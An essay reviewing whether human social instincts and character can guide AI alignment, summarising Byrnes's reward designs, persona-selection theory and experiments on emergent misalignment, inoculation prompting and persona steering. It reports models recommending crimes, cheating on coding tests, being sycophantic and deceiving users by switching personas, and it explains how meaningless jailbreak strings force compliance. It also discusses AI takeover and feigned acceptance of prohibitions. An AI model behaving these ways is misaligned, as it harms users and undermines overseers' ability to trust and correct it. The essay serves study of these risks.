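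Turner and Pope's own explanation is called shard theory. They point out that genes can't specify everything a person will value, because they can't contain a circuit for a particular brother or friend. Genes supply fairly crude rewards, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to them. This leaves an adult with many separate influences on their decisions, called shards, each of which is active in situations like those that formed it. Someone with a shard for looking after their brother cares about the brother, not the reward that formed the shard. This would explain why most people wouldn't press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it killed someone they loved.

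If AI systems learn in this way, engineers need to know which crude rewards, in which circumstances, lead to which values, but they don't need a reward function that captures human values exactly. Turner admitted that he could explain only parts of how people come to care about others. When a reader doubted that anyone had ever explained anything in human psychology mechanistically, Turner replied with an outline that used letters as placeholders for the reward circuits and childhood experiences.

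### Evolution and unequal power

The most direct objection was that parental care and empathy evolved because they helped people's ancestors to reproduce. An AI will face no such pressure, so one reader called any plan that relied on empathy hopelessly naive. Turner answered that the same reasoning would imply that aeroplanes can't fly, because nobody bred them for flight. Evolution explains why people have a learning process that leads to empathy, but engineers could copy that process without repeating the evolution that produced it.

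This addresses the objection as the reader stated it. Other readers suspected that evolution had also balanced many rewards so finely that a rough copy wouldn't work. Turner thought the evidence for that much complexity was surprisingly weak, given how much deep learning achieves with simple training rules. But nobody can be sure until someone finds the mechanism.

The history of flight also suggests that designers can learn from nature what to aim for without learning how to build it. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips, and decided that an aircraft should bank into a turn as well. The brothers couldn't work out how to do this with artificial wings until Wilbur idly twisted a long cardboard box in their bicycle shop.

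A more worrying objection is that people's care for others may depend on their having roughly equal power. People often treat much weaker creatures, such as farm animals, badly. One critic thought a person who had always been able to destroy any opposition probably wouldn't care much about others, and even a reader who defended Turner's argument agreed. The critic added that a strong, healthy person may support protection for the weak because they could fall ill and need it themselves, whereas an AI that never expected to be weak would have no such reason.

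Others pointed to loving parents, vegans and people who dote on their pets. Pope found this variation encouraging because picking the most caring of about 1,000 people takes only ten bits of selection (2¹⁰ is 1,024). He therefore thought engineers who understood the mechanism behind caring could make it much stronger. But even the most caring person in a thousand has always lived among people who could resist them, so their behavior doesn't show how they would act if no one could.

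### A circuit for caring

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has spent years trying to supply the missing mechanism. He assumes that somebody will eventually build AGI that learns much as a brain does, making it quite different from a language model. It would plan using a learned model of the world, and a reward function would strengthen the thoughts that led to good results. Programmers could choose any reward function, and Byrnes considers that choice the most important one for safety. He expects the obvious choices to produce a ruthless system that lies whenever lying is to its advantage.

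In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to a neural network that starts with random weights. Genes specify circuits in the steering subsystem that determine what feels good or bad.

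These circuits can't interpret what the cortex has learned. The cortex stores everything a person knows about their friends as unlabelled patterns of activity, and the genes can't specify in advance which pattern will mean "Zoe is upset". Byrnes proposes that the brain gets round this in four steps:

1. Brainstem circuits detect crude signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal.
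2. The brain learns which thoughts usually accompany that signal, so that merely thinking of Zoe can also switch it on.
3. Separately, the brain learns to link the cortex's pattern for each feeling with the feeling itself. For example, it links the pattern for stress with real stress in the body.
4. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain ignores its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. If the pattern for stress is active at that moment, the likely reason is that Zoe seems stressed, and the link from step 3 passes this on to the steering subsystem.

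The steering subsystem then turns Zoe's apparent feelings into a reward. In simplified form:

reward = importance × friendship × apparent pleasure.

Importance is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with the person. Friendship is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and apparent pleasure is negative if the person seems to be suffering. Suppose someone's boss and neighbour both count as friends (+1) and both look unhappy (−2), but dealing with the boss feels three times as important (3 versus 1). Multiplying the three values gives a reward of −6 for the boss's unhappiness and −2 for the neighbour's. An enemy (−1) who mattered as much as the neighbour and looked just as unhappy would produce a reward of +2.

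Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. It responds strongly to eye contact, and a person making eye contact is usually thinking about whoever they are looking at. People therefore learn to want others to be pleased with them in particular. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds. The table shows what Anna would want in each case.

| | Ben isn't thinking about Anna | Ben is thinking about Anna |
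|---|---|---|
| Anna sees Ben as a friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants him to be pleased with her |
| Anna sees Ben as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes would probably leave the two hostile rewards out of an AI. He argues that an AI could stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims, without feeling spite.

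The rewards have to respond to thoughts as well as sights, because Byrnes expects a learned desire to fade once it stops predicting reward. If spiders felt bad only when visible, people would learn to close their eyes. He therefore doubts that an AI would stay kind merely because kindness had once been useful. One critic saw no need for an innate social drive, because kindness stays useful. Someone who moves from a religious town to a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer impresses anyone, but being nice to people still works. This may be true of people who still need others' goodwill, but a very powerful AI might not need it.

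### Why Byrnes wants both sympathy and approval

An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Byrnes thinks a powerful one might strap everybody to tables with heroin drips, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel nothing but pleasure. He believes people feel a mild version of this desire, such as the temptation to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink.

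Sympathy can also make people look away. Anna finds it unpleasant to watch her friend Ben suffer, and she can end that feeling by helping him, thinking about something else, or persuading herself that he is fine or doesn't matter.

Approval Reward counteracts both tendencies, because someone who enjoys being thought considerate has a reason to respect a friend's refusal and to stay with a friend in distress. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that people can also get this reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and that the habit develops into pride and a stable self-image.

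An AI with Approval Reward but no sympathy, however, would not directly care whether people were happy. The desire for approval already leads people to flatter others and compete for credit. A superintelligence that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more.

### How much of this anyone has tested

Byrnes is open about which parts of the theory he trusts. The table compares his confidence with the evidence.

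| Claim | Byrnes's confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innate circuits react to members of the same species | "Rock-solid" | Nearly all animals treat their own kind differently, for instance in mating and parenting |
| The cortex learns its concepts from scratch | "Rock-solid" | Disputed, since by Byrnes's own account most evolutionary psychologists think the genes specify more |
| The brain briefly ignores its own sensations to register other people's feelings | Fairly high | An inference from research on attention and learning, with no direct test |
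| One circuit produces compassion, spite and the desire for approval | Speculative and "oversimplified at best" | Nobody has identified the neurons for "friend" and "enemy" |

Studies of rats offer some indirect support for Byrnes's theory. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed trapped companions, but only when the rats were on friendly terms. A year later, Márquez and colleagues found that rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat. Byrnes acknowledges that both results could be explained without his circuit, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. The theory also predicts that thrill-seekers care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, but he hasn't checked this. A May 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still describes the account as a sketch.

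A comment on *Social drives 1* gave two examples that seem to contradict the idea of a single scale from friend to enemy: people admire their rivals, and a soldier may feel real compassion for an injured opponent. Byrnes had suggested to another reader that people switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy. That could be true, but if the switching is fast enough, almost any mixture of feelings fits the theory. Many different reward functions can also explain the same behaviour, so neuroscientists would have to find the neurons responsible to confirm the theory. Byrnes suggests they start with a known face detector in the brainstem and study each group of cells it connects to.

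### How Byrnes's plan could fail

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what would happen if programmers put both rewards into a powerful AI. One danger is that the AI would care about the wrong things. The human circuit responds to crude signs such as faces and voices, so people can feel sorry for a teddy bear but be indifferent to human beings they regard as less than human. An AI with a similar circuit might ignore people or divert resources from them to toys.

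Byrnes also worries that people are honest only because they might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would find out. However, he noticed that he feels the same shame when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concluded that he mainly cares about being an honest person, and that this kind of pride could survive a great difference in power. This is one man's introspection, and he has never had such power. He gives the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and in Byrnes's opinion stayed fairly humble, but Lee still needed other people to carry out his orders.

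Byrnes asks where pride in honesty comes from. Someone may become a proud wine expert because their friends admire wine experts, or because they love wine, come to admire others who know about it, and want their respect. He distrusts the first kind of pride for an AI, because it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, and both win approval. He would rather give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and hope that it came to admire clear, truthful people and wanted to be like them. He isn't sure how this works in humans, and admits that nobody would propose anything so convoluted if they hadn't seen it in people.

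The AI's long-term aims could also weaken its virtues. An AI that wanted everyone to be blissful and also respected social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. Byrnes hopes the AI would also take pride in its long-term effect on the world, and so would notice this pattern and stop. Training poses another dilemma for him. If people keep correcting the AI's sense of right and wrong, it will eventually meet situations in which their corrections no longer reflect what they meant, but if they stop, its understanding will change until the earlier corrections no longer mean what they did.

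He calls all this "very very far short" of a plan, which would need a list of assumptions and a way to test each one. He also does not think a good upbringing could replace the reward function. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he says it is tempting but mistaken to think that people need only raise an AGI in a loving family.

### Norms and institutions

Gillian Hadfield, who studies the rules that hold societies together, draws a different lesson from the human example. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that people behave well largely because groups decide together which actions are acceptable and bystanders punish those who break the rules. In hunter-gatherer camps, for instance, anyone present when there is food gets to eat, but others may criticize or expel anyone who never contributes. Such rules began in talk around the fire, and growing societies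 later added chiefs, courts and constitutions to settle disputes about them.

On this view, it is a mistake to extract values from individuals and put them into a machine. Hadfield wants AI to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to join an unfamiliar group and work out what its members will punish. Memorised rules don't provide this. For example, an image generator that had learned not to draw only white men produced absurd pictures of German soldiers in 1943, whereas a human designer would have asked what the pictures were for. The ICML abstract of *Alignment is social* also proposes citizen juries to oversee what AI systems do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most training serves company policies or individual users rather than the broad interests of society.

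Hadfield's history of institutions is a plausible interpretation, but it doesn't measure how much of people's good conduct comes from institutions rather than from their own motives. In August 2025 her group was testing whether AI agents find a community's rules more easily if their instructions draw attention to who gets punished. She left open whether the agents needed this help and had no results to report on this.

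The two accounts are partly compatible, because norms work only on people who care what others think of them, and Approval Reward would explain why they care. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that Approval Reward also depends on norms. Anna may earn approval by scolding a liar, but only if others already take scolding as a sign that she values honesty. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for selfish reasons, such as when they want pizza and a sister insists on sushi. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person values, and people can use it to win approval.

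The problem of power is worse under Hadfield's account. Voudouris and colleagues observe that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems as they do people. Institutions might restrain many AI agents of similar strength, because the agents could punish one another. But if human decency depends mainly on punishment, engineers can learn very little from it about how to make an AI safe when nobody can punish it.

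### What one species can show

People prove that at least one process produces general intelligences that care about others, which refutes any theory that rules this out. One of Turner's readers liked to check whether each theory of intelligent agents allowed for human beings. But a single case can't show how many other processes would have the same result. The world's eight billion people aren't independent tests, because they share nearly all their genes, a similar body and a long, dependent childhood. None of them has ever been more capable than everyone else combined. Another participant in these discussions suggested training simple artificial agents with human-like social instincts and giving some of them far more computing power than the rest, to see whether they still behaved well. This would test the effect of power on behavior much more directly than any study of people.

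A mathematical account could help with the balance between the two rewards. Byrnes argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some setting in between should work. He concedes that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting. Suppose an AI acts whenever doing so increases

w × happiness + pride,

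where w is the strength of its sympathy, happiness is other people's, and pride is its own. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Action | Change in happiness | Change in pride | The AI does it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks off its work to comfort someone | +10 | −1 | w is above 0.1 |
| Drugs a city against its will | +1,000 | −500 | w is above 0.5 |
| Drugs the city with a much better drug | +10,000 | −500 | w is above 0.05 |

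When only the ordinary drug is available, any w between 0.1 and 0.5 gives an AI that comforts people without drugging them. Once the better drug exists, no value of w works, because any AI sympathetic enough to comfort people will also drug the city. An AI that invents new technology changes its own options, so a value of w that passed every test beforehand could still fail.

The formula also suggests a remedy. If the loss of pride from drugging people were always more than half the gain in happiness, any w up to 0.5 would be safe however good the drug became. This is easy to prove, but mathematics alone can't establish whether pride works that way in people or would in a machine. Byrnes plans to look for clues in personality research, because he thinks differences between people lie largely in the strength of their innate drives. He wants to know which drive strengths produce adults who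 tell the truth and respect other people's wishes.

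## Training experiments that test human character as a guide to AI behaviour

Byrnes studies human instincts to design a machine that nobody has built. Language models already exist and learned from human writing, so researchers can test directly whether knowledge of human character predicts how the models behave. They usually train a model on one narrow behaviour and see what else changes.

### The persona selection model

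In February 2026 Marks and colleagues coined the name "persona selection model" for an idea that others had discussed for years. The idea is that a model learns in pre-training to portray characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and AI systems from stories. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. Marks and colleagues compare the underlying model to an author, and they think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's aims and beliefs even if the model itself has none.

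Their working rule is to ask what sort of character would produce this response in this context. Training on the response should make the Assistant more like that character. In terms of probability, this is Bayes' rule:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × P(response | context, character),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model initially gives a 90 per cent probability to a conscientious Assistant, 9 per cent to a careless one and 1 per cent to a malicious one. A conscientious programmer leaves an unexplained security hole in 1 per cent of programs, a careless one in 10 per cent and a malicious one in 50 per cent. With these invented numbers, two training examples are enough to change the picture.

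| Training examples | Conscientious | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Two programs with security holes | 3% | 26% | 72% |
| Two programs with holes that the user asked for | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Two programs with holes, if careless programmers leave them as often as malicious ones do | Under 1% | 90% | 10% |

If the user asked for the holes, all three characters would write them, so the examples are not evidence of character. The prediction also depends heavily on how often careless programmers make such mistakes. That rate is a fact about people, or at least about the people in the training text, so it can't be derived from probability theory. Marks and colleagues don't claim that training follows Bayes' rule exactly, and they think the evidence counts against the strictest version of that view.

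### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. This behaviour, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, affected 20 per cent of answers to eight questions they had selected, but only 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance. A critic later pointed out that a jailbroken GPT-4o, one whose safety training no longer restrained it, did about as badly on the 48 questions.

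Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This fits the working rule, since a teacher who writes flawed code for a lesson isn't malicious.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

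Knowledge of human character seems to have explained emergent misalignment only after it was discovered. The blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports second-hand that safety experts failed to predict the result in a preregistered survey. A reader of Marks and colleagues' explanation objected that they could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so a model that learned to write it and remained kind would also have seemed consistent with human character. The reply was that the training examples didn't look like honest mistakes. By one estimate, about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. This is a fair answer, but nobody had written it down before the experiment.

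Two related results are harder to explain any other way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Another model was trained to answer like the kindly Terminator of the second film. When its instructions gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like that film's murderous Terminator instead.

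In other cases the working rule gives no clear answer. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow perceived malign intent in the examples. Few people would have inferred a wish to harm humanity from a liking for bad recorder playing. A psychologist could check whether odd tastes and malice occur together in the kind of text that models learn from, but without such a check the experiment's result is the only evidence for this explanation.

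The security-course result may not hold generally either. Nadaf repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model and collected 400 answers from each trained version. The versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational data. If only intent mattered, the educational versions should have given fewer misaligned answers.

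### Asking for the bad behaviour

In October 2025 two groups described a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in an instruction added to each training example, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, cheating on programming tests and odd tastes, while the models still learned each narrow behaviour. An instruction that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical one that omitted the errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. The security-course experiment had already hinted at these results,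 so inoculation prompting is a better example of prediction than emergent misalignment is.

Some details still don't fit a simple explanation based on character. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil. After training, a short instruction about the security of the model's code could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that instruction had never appeared in training. Tan and colleagues call some of these results mysterious.

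The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when they replaced the word "behave" with "respond". They also sketched a mathematical account that doesn't mention character. Let T measure how strongly a model shows some trait. Then:

change in T without the instruction = k × (T that training rewards − T that the instruction produced before training).

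The number k measures how much of the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose a model cheats on 5 per cent of programming tasks, and every training example contains cheating. Ordinary training would raise its cheating to 100 per cent. If an instruction already makes the untrained model cheat 80 per cent of the time, training with that instruction can add only 20 percentage points. With k equal to 1, the trained model would then cheat 25 per cent of the time without the instruction. If the instruction made the untrained model cheat every time, training would add nothing, and the rate without the instruction would stay at 5 per cent.

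The formula also predicts when inoculation will do harm. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief replies while asking for brevity. The model learned to be almost as playful as it would have without the request, but hardly any briefer. When they instead used empathetic, playful replies and asked for playfulness, the model failed to learn empathy, because the request had already made its replies more empathetic. Across 32 measurements, k was consistently close to 1.

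An engineer can use this formula without any theory of why people are playful or cruel, by trying instructions on the model before training and measuring the result. In four out of five cases, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better when used in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, so by the formula they should have had no effect, yet training with them reduced cheating. Wichers and colleagues present the account as a rough approximation, and they had to test its main assumption, that k stays about the same from trait to trait, by measurement.

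### Features inside the network

As a model processes text, its artificial neurons produce lists of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers into features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad advice. They then added or subtracted each one while the model ran, a technique called steering.

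The feature with the most influence on misalignment, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues named the features after finding them, by reading the texts that activated them, so the search didn't require a theory of character. But the results were what one would expect from the persona selection model, and the search could easily have found features for programming errors instead.

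The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test. Misalignment appeared in those tests only when the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues started with a trait and looked for its representation in a model. They compared the model's activations under instructions to show the trait with its activations under instructions to suppress it. The difference is a persona vector. They obtained vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and showed that these can be used to predict and control personality changes caused by fine-tuning. This method relied more on everyday psychology, which supplied the traits before the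 measurement. Marks and colleagues add that the vector for evil breaks down into parts such as insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation.

In later work, Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from a model not yet trained to misbehave. Blocking these directions during training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model without this training produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, at least in this model. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it isn't yet a practical remedy.

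*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent from steering single features in four other models. It also examines whether ordinary human writing could cause emergent misalignment, and concludes that relevant subject matter isn't enough. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, also plays an important part, which an account based purely on character would not predict.

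Superficial properties of the data can also distort the results. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with about 120 examples of secure code, which suggested that the damage was easy to undo. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar recovery that seemed almost immediate but depended largely on the length of the responses. Response length may not explain Wang and colleagues' result, but anyone who attributes such a recovery to a change of character has to rule it out.

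*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors aren't uniquely identifiable. More than one vector can fit the same evidence, as with the reward functions that researchers infer from behaviour. A vector that makes a model act wickedly may therefore not be the model's own representation of wickedness.

### Stories about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters from pre-training, then changing what a model reads about AI should change how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) stated this hypothesis and then tested it by pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training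 weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

This is the clearest success for reasoning about characters, because the prediction came before the experiment. But the prediction required very little psychology. Someone who thought of a language model only as a machine that repeats patterns in its training text might have made it too.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that is harder to explain as repetition. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when users told it to answer as Pangolin. It had inferred the character's behaviour from a description.

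### How far a trait spreads

During the second half of 2026, several groups tried to predict how far a trained behaviour would spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it in others, such as home repairs. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve that leaves a share p below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For each pair of fields, the results fell close to a line:

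z(rate in the other field) = α + β × z(rate in the trained field).

The table shows what this means if α is −1, with two invented values for the slope β.

| Unsafe answers in the trained field | Other field, β = 0.5 | Other field, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 31% | 23% |
| 98% | 50% | 31% |

Changing the usual training settings moved models along the line without changing the line much, so models became safer in the other field mainly by learning less in the trained one. Training different layers did change the slope, β. For medicine and home repairs, β was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the trait spread almost completely to other fields.

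The line also made useful predictions about a model that wasn't used to fit it. It typically accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy and 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice. But for one pair of fields, one model had a slope of only 0.16, while the other four had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66. The line is a pattern in measurements, not a theorem, so a new model might not follow it.

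*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a behaviour stays tied to the instructions under which a model learned it. The paper suggests that each model has a default persona that influences all its others, so changes to the default should spread to the other personas, while changes to a special-purpose persona should not. Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models under 15 different instructions. Models trained to mention goblins as "a helpful assistant" also did so under most other instructions, but with some more unusual personas, the behaviour appeared only under the persona used in training.

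Before any training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the activations under each instruction were from those of the default persona. Greater distance went with less spreading, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another. To test whether this relationship was causal, they trained a playful persona to answer as the default would. Cheating that the model later learned under the playful persona spread completely. Without this step, the cheating rate had been 18.5 points higher under that persona than elsewhere. A penalty for changing the default persona had the opposite effect. During reinforcement learning, it reduced cheating from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, and the model's accuracy still improved.

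*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise used activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions a model would answer badly afterwards. A psychologist could not have made any of these forecasts by thinking about characters. The methods also don't depend on whether "persona" is the right word for what the activations represent.

Nadaf came closest to testing reasoning about character against a purely mechanical explanation. If a model treats its training examples as evidence about their author, bad advice in four fields should do more damage than the same amount in one, because it suggests an author who is reckless in general. If misalignment is a by-product of how training adjusts the weights, spreading the examples across fields should dilute it. Spreading them out made the model worse, as the author explanation predicts. But the strongest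 version of that explanation also predicted that the network could shift towards a bad persona while barely disturbing what it had already learned. Nadaf found no direction that allowed this. The persona directions were about seven times as stiff as random ones, meaning that shifts along them disturbed earlier learning more.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that emergent misalignment occurs because harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than because the model adopts a bad persona. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while requiring it to keep answering questionnaires correctly in the role of many different characters. If the Assistant still became malicious, a change of persona would be enough to explain emergent misalignment.

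### Mistakes that no character would make

Marks and colleagues list three kinds of behaviour that seem to contradict their account. Models good at advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user this was incorrect, then apologised and called it correct. Some meaningless strings of words and symbols, which researchers find by automated search, can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

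They attribute each case to the model portraying the Assistant badly. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. An actor given contradictory stage directions may perform incoherently, and a drunk author may make a character do anything.

The persona selection model could become impossible to refute if human-like behaviour counted in its favour and behaviour unlike any human's counted only against the language model's competence. Marks and colleagues do say what would count as evidence against it, such as a character whose lines contain coded messages from the author to the reader. But an observer would first have to tell a code from a mistake.

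The explanation for meaningless strings can be tested separately. The search selects strings that make a reply begin with an opening such as "Sure, here's", and Marks and colleagues argue that the model then continues in character for someone who has already agreed. If so, starting the reply with that opening should make the model comply without any string, and it often does. The explanation for the arithmetic examples has less support. Marks and colleagues guess that the model expects the Assistant both to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions and to be knowledgeable. To test this, researchers could train away the habit of answering "no" and see whether the contradictions stop. If mistakes come from limited ability, they should also become rarer in more capable models, but almost every other theory predicts that too.

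### Whether anything besides the persona has aims

Even a perfect understanding of the Assistant might not be enough to predict how an AI system will behave. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable aims of its own. The view at the other extreme is that the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims.

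Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training creates a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know about them, so in the second case the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest. Someone who studied only the characters' honesty would miss this deception. One reader suggested testing whether a lie detector that works on the lying Alice would also detect the switch to Bob.

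One of their own experiments shows how hard it is to choose between these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user would flip a coin to decide between asking a probability puzzle, of a kind Claude tends to like, and asking for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. In many versions of this test, the same model before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about half.

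So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This counts against the view that a post-trained model only predicts text. But the experiment is compatible with both a shoggoth that has acquired the same preferences and an operating system that lets the Assistant's traits affect other characters.

Aims can arise without personas. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, with no human examples to imitate. The more reinforcement learning developers use on a language model, the more room there is for something similar to happen. Marks and colleagues noticed no decline in the usefulness of their account during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training, but they consider a later decline plausible. Most of the experiments on personas involved brief fine-tuning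 of small or fairly old models, so they can't settle the matter.

### Whether safe motives must be human-like

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce alien motives. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarised and answered their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* On his account, it has three premises:

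1. Training produces a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards.
2. The world that an AI with such drives would most want contains almost nothing people value.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had descendants but gave them many other desires. Carlsmith replies that evolution couldn't have made people want reproductive fitness itself, because until recently nobody had that concept. Like Dalrymple, he thinks pre-training helps, because it gives a language model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness that later training can aim at. He also argues that people who treat bizarre AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

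Carlsmith still thinks that AI motives may well be strange, but his main reply is that strange motives needn't be fatal. The second premise concerns what an AI would do if it reshaped the whole future to suit its desires. He accepts that even slightly wrong values could be disastrous in that case, so he doesn't want anyone to build such a system with current methods. He wants AI that follows instructions and rejects any opportunity to deceive people or seize power. An AI could reject these actions in themselves, as a person might refuse to steal whatever the benefits, even if it didn't want the same future as people do.

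Carlsmith compares an AI's refusal to seize power to image recognition. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, and specially designed images can fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. Likewise, an AI's reasons for refusing could be just as foreign to human thinking and still be good enough, provided it refuses every time it really has the chance.

The comparison leaves out an important difference, since a classifier that mislabels an image doesn't look for ways around its own rules. Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't quite cover. He also concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will apply its prohibitions in new situations, and that an AI might only pretend to have accepted those prohibitions. He considers it "extremely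 dangerous" to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and would do so only briefly, to get help making later systems safe. He wrote this shortly before joining Anthropic, though he was speaking for himself.

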